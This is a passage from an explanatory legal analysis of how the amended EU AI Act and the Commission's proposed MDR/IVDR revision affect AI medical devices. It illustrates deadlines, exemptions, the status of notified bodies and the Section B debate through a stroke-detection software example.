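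Machine makers will still face some AI requirements. The Commission must add these to the machinery law through delegated acts, which are binding rules it adopts under a power given by a law. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, human oversight and quality management, and must apply by 2 August 2028, the day the rules for medical devices start to apply.

### Deadlines on the way to August 2028

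The regulation sets several earlier deadlines for the Commission and the notified bodies.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Commission guidelines on combining AI Act duties with existing product procedures |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission delegated acts limiting duties that product law already matches |
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance on monitoring after sale, with a voluntary template |
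| 28 January 2028 | Notified bodies' applications for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Start of the high-risk requirements for devices |

The delegated acts could change the most for manufacturers. Under the new Article 2(13), the European Commission can use them to limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 of the AI Act. It can do so only if a law in Section A already protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and if the limitation does not lower the AI Act's overall level of protection. The Commission must specify which AI systems benefit, which duties it limits and how far.

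For the stroke software, parts of the quality-management duties are a plausible candidate because the MDR already requires a quality-management system. The duty to examine training scans for bias is a much less likely candidate because the MDR has no clear equivalent.

These acts may come too late to help with the first certificates. Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by three more. If the Commission adopted an act on the last permitted day and notified it at once, manufacturers might not know that it was final until 2 November 2027, or 2 February 2028 with an extension. That would leave them nine or six months before the rules apply. A manufacturer that allowed a year for its conformity assessment would already have submitted its file in August 2027, so it would have had to prepare for every duty in full. Parliament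 and the Council can shorten the wait if both declare early that they will not object.

The guidelines due a day earlier will explain how a manufacturer can use the AI Act's existing provisions for combining documentation, risk management and quality management with its MDR procedures. They cannot remove a duty, but they could settle some of the practical questions that device makers raised in 2025. The Commission must also ask the standards bodies, "without undue delay", for standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. Such standards might resolve the industry's worry about ISO 14971, but the regulation gives no date for them.

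Some smaller changes also affect devices:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones called small mid-caps, may submit simplified technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of the device industry.
- Manufacturers may test high-risk AI in products under Section A in real conditions before they market it. This partly answers MedTech Europe's fear that a clinical study would trigger all the high-risk requirements. The MDR's own rules on such studies still apply.
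- AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The stroke software gains nothing from this, because a missed stroke is dangerous.

Under a new provision, products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. This will not help device makers, because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices.

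### The gap in the rules for notified bodies

Notified bodies under the MDR or the IVDR must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Until then they can assess AI requirements if an authority has already checked their independence and expertise in AI. The regulation also adds a list of codes for the types of AI that a body may assess. A body certifying the stroke software would presumably need the codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images.

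It is unclear whether a notified body that applies in time may keep assessing AI while it waits for a decision. Article 43(3) sets only the deadline for applying. According to recital 18, these bodies may assess AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so their power to do so would end in late January 2028, six months before the requirements start. A recital cannot override an article, and a court might well let the bodies continue while their applications are pending. Still, a manufacturer that expects its certificate in spring 2028 has good reason to ask its notified body when it plans to apply.

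The regulation allows bodies to submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for such a procedure. For medical devices, the single application therefore also depends on the MDR and the IVDR.

### Devices already on sale

The original Article 111(2) exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design changed significantly on or after that date. For devices, this cut-off came a year before the requirements started to apply. Read literally, the article did not exempt stroke software launched in January 2027, which would have had to comply from August 2027. The new version sets the cut-off at the date the requirements start to apply, so for devices the cut-off moved by two years, although the requirements were delayed by only one.

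Recital 39 keeps the Commission's rule that one lawful sale before the cut-off exempts all units of the same type and model. The table shows how this applies to the stroke software.

| Stroke software | Do the high-risk requirements apply? |
|---|---|
| First sold in 2027, design unchanged | No, including for copies sold after August 2028 |
| Same model, significantly redesigned in 2029 | Yes, in full, including the conformity assessment |
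| New model, first sold in September 2028 | Yes, from the first sale |

The new model would have been exempt if the company had launched it in July 2028. A redesign before August 2028 would not have ended the exemption either, because only changes made from that date count. Companies therefore have an incentive to release new versions in the first half of 2028, though each version still needs any approval the MDR requires. It remains uncertain how much retraining counts as a significant change in design.

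The exemption is temporary for high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities", whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. This could matter a great deal for medical devices, since public hospitals are major customers in many member states, but the regulation does not specify whether a public hospital is a public authority.

It is arguable whether a public hospital counts as an "authority". A hospital that a city or region owns and runs is part of the public sector, and its patients need protection as much as people who deal with a tax office. But "authority" usually suggests a body that exercises official powers, and the legislators did not use the broader phrase "bodies governed by public law" here, as they did in Article 27 of the AI Act, on fundamental rights impact assessments. The manufacturer of the stroke software would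 be wise to plan for August 2030 if it sells to public hospitals. It would probably have to change the product for private clinics too, unless it maintained two versions.

### The Commission's plan to move devices to Section B

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would mainly revise the MDR and the IVDR. The Commission adopted it on 16 December 2025, four weeks after the Digital Omnibus, which had left devices in Section A. Article 4 of the proposal would move both laws to Section B as soon as the revision entered into force, while most other changes would apply six months later.

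The stroke software would then be in the same position as a car's lane-keeping system, still high-risk but without direct requirements for its maker. Hospitals would also lose their direct duties as deployers, such as monitoring the software in use. Article 2(2) lists the few articles that apply to Section B products, including one on real-world testing that was added to the list in July 2026. Read literally, it would also exclude the transparency duties in Article 50. The AI Act would then not require a high-risk diagnostic chatbot to tell patients that they are dealing with AI, but would still require this of a class I chatbot.

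The Commission could put AI requirements into device law through a delegated act amending the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the MDR, through implementing acts, or through common specifications. In each case it would have to take into account the AI Act's requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, which include data governance and human oversight. It would not have to do the same for Section 3, which contains the quality management duties and the duties of deployers.

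The proposal does not oblige the Commission to use these powers. According to recital 23, it "may" do so "where needed", and there is no deadline. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026), in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*, wrote that the Commission would be required to set AI requirements for devices, but the text only allows it to. Under the machinery law, by contrast, the Commission must adopt rules that reflect the AI Act's main requirements and apply by August 2028. That law also lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards until it has its own. Under the proposal for devices, the high-risk requirements could disappear before anything replaced them.

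### How new software classes would change what is high-risk

The same proposal would change the MDR's risk classes, which could affect which devices are high-risk under the AI Act, whichever section they are in. The Commission wants to revise Rule 11, which the law firm Gleiss Lutz described as heavily criticised, so that some software falls into a lower class. A speaker quoted by RAPS said the aim is to align the classes better with clinical risk. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) identifies not needing a notified body as the main benefit. Software that no longer needs one also stops being high-risk under Article 6(1).

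The stroke software would probably stay above class I, because missing a stroke can cause serious harm. The class of less critical software would depend largely on how authorities interpret the new rule. COCIR, a trade association whose members include makers of medical imaging equipment, objected in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that key terms such as "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" were too open to interpretation.

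A lower class could leave some manufacturers worse off. If emergency triage software dropped to class I, it could still be high-risk under Annex III, and its maker would then have to meet the AI Act's requirements directly from 2 December 2027 rather than 2 August 2028.

The proposal would also widen the exception for devices that hospitals make themselves. A hospital could pass its own stroke software to another hospital if patient safety or public health justified the transfer, and could keep using the software for up to ten years after learning that an equivalent product was on the market. In-house devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1), so more patients might be treated with AI that never has to meet the high-risk requirements.

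### The arguments over the sectoral route

MedTech Europe said the May deal was not the outcome it had sought and that the MDR revision would be critical to resolving the remaining issues. It welcomed the later date, although it had asked for 2029. Olbrechts (2026) made the association's case for the sectoral route in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*. He argued that the risks of AI in a device are inseparable from the device, so the same specialists should assess them together. He gave the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer, whose maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale. In his view, a separate conformity procedure for the AI would repeat this work without making patients safer.

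The example overstates the problem, because the AI Act already provides for a single assessment under the MDR procedure. BVMed argues more precisely that the EU should add to the MDR only the AI requirements that the MDR does not already cover. The delegated acts under Article 2(13) are supposed to do something similar, since they also require the Commission to compare the two laws duty by duty. But under the adopted regulation, every duty will apply from August 2028 unless the Commission limits it, whereas under the proposal none would apply directly and the Commission would have to add each one.

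This difference matters to critics such as van Kolfschooten, Solaiman and Onitiu, who want the safeguards to apply now. Olbrechts accepted that for a time neither set of rules might clearly apply. He proposed writing specific AI requirements into Annex I of the MDR, with clear application dates, to cover Section 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III as well as Section 2. That would meet much of the critics' objection, but Parliament and the Council would have to change the Commission's text. He also conceded that not all notified bodies have the expertise to assess AI, a problem that moving the law to another list would not solve.

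Besides giving device makers the extra time that Raposo criticised, the adopted regulation allows the Commission to reduce the requirements. Until the Commission uses that power, device makers will have largely the same duties in 2028 that they would have had in 2027.

### Where the proposal stands

According to the Council of the EU's progress report of 5 June, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), several member states support limiting the AI Act's application to devices. Some want to give the Commission more powers to set AI requirements in device law. Member states have also questioned several of the proposal's new powers to amend requirements by delegated act. Cutting back those powers would weaken one of the main ways of bringing AI requirements into the MDR, unless member states wrote the requirements into the law themselves.

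Parliament's Committee on Public Health is in charge of the proposal, with the German Christian Democrat Oliver Schenk as rapporteur, and the internal market committee is to give an opinion. As of June, Parliament aimed to vote on its position in early 2027. The Council must also agree on a common position before the two can negotiate a final text.

If those negotiations took a year, the revision might enter into force in the first half of 2028, shortly before the high-risk requirements are due to start. By then, a manufacturer planning a launch that autumn would already have paid for most of the work needed to meet them. If the talks ran past August 2028, the requirements would start as planned and could then stop applying when the revision took effect. The maker of the stroke software cannot safely wait for the outcome, because without an agreement it would need a certificate covering the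 AI requirements for any new model from 2 August 2028.
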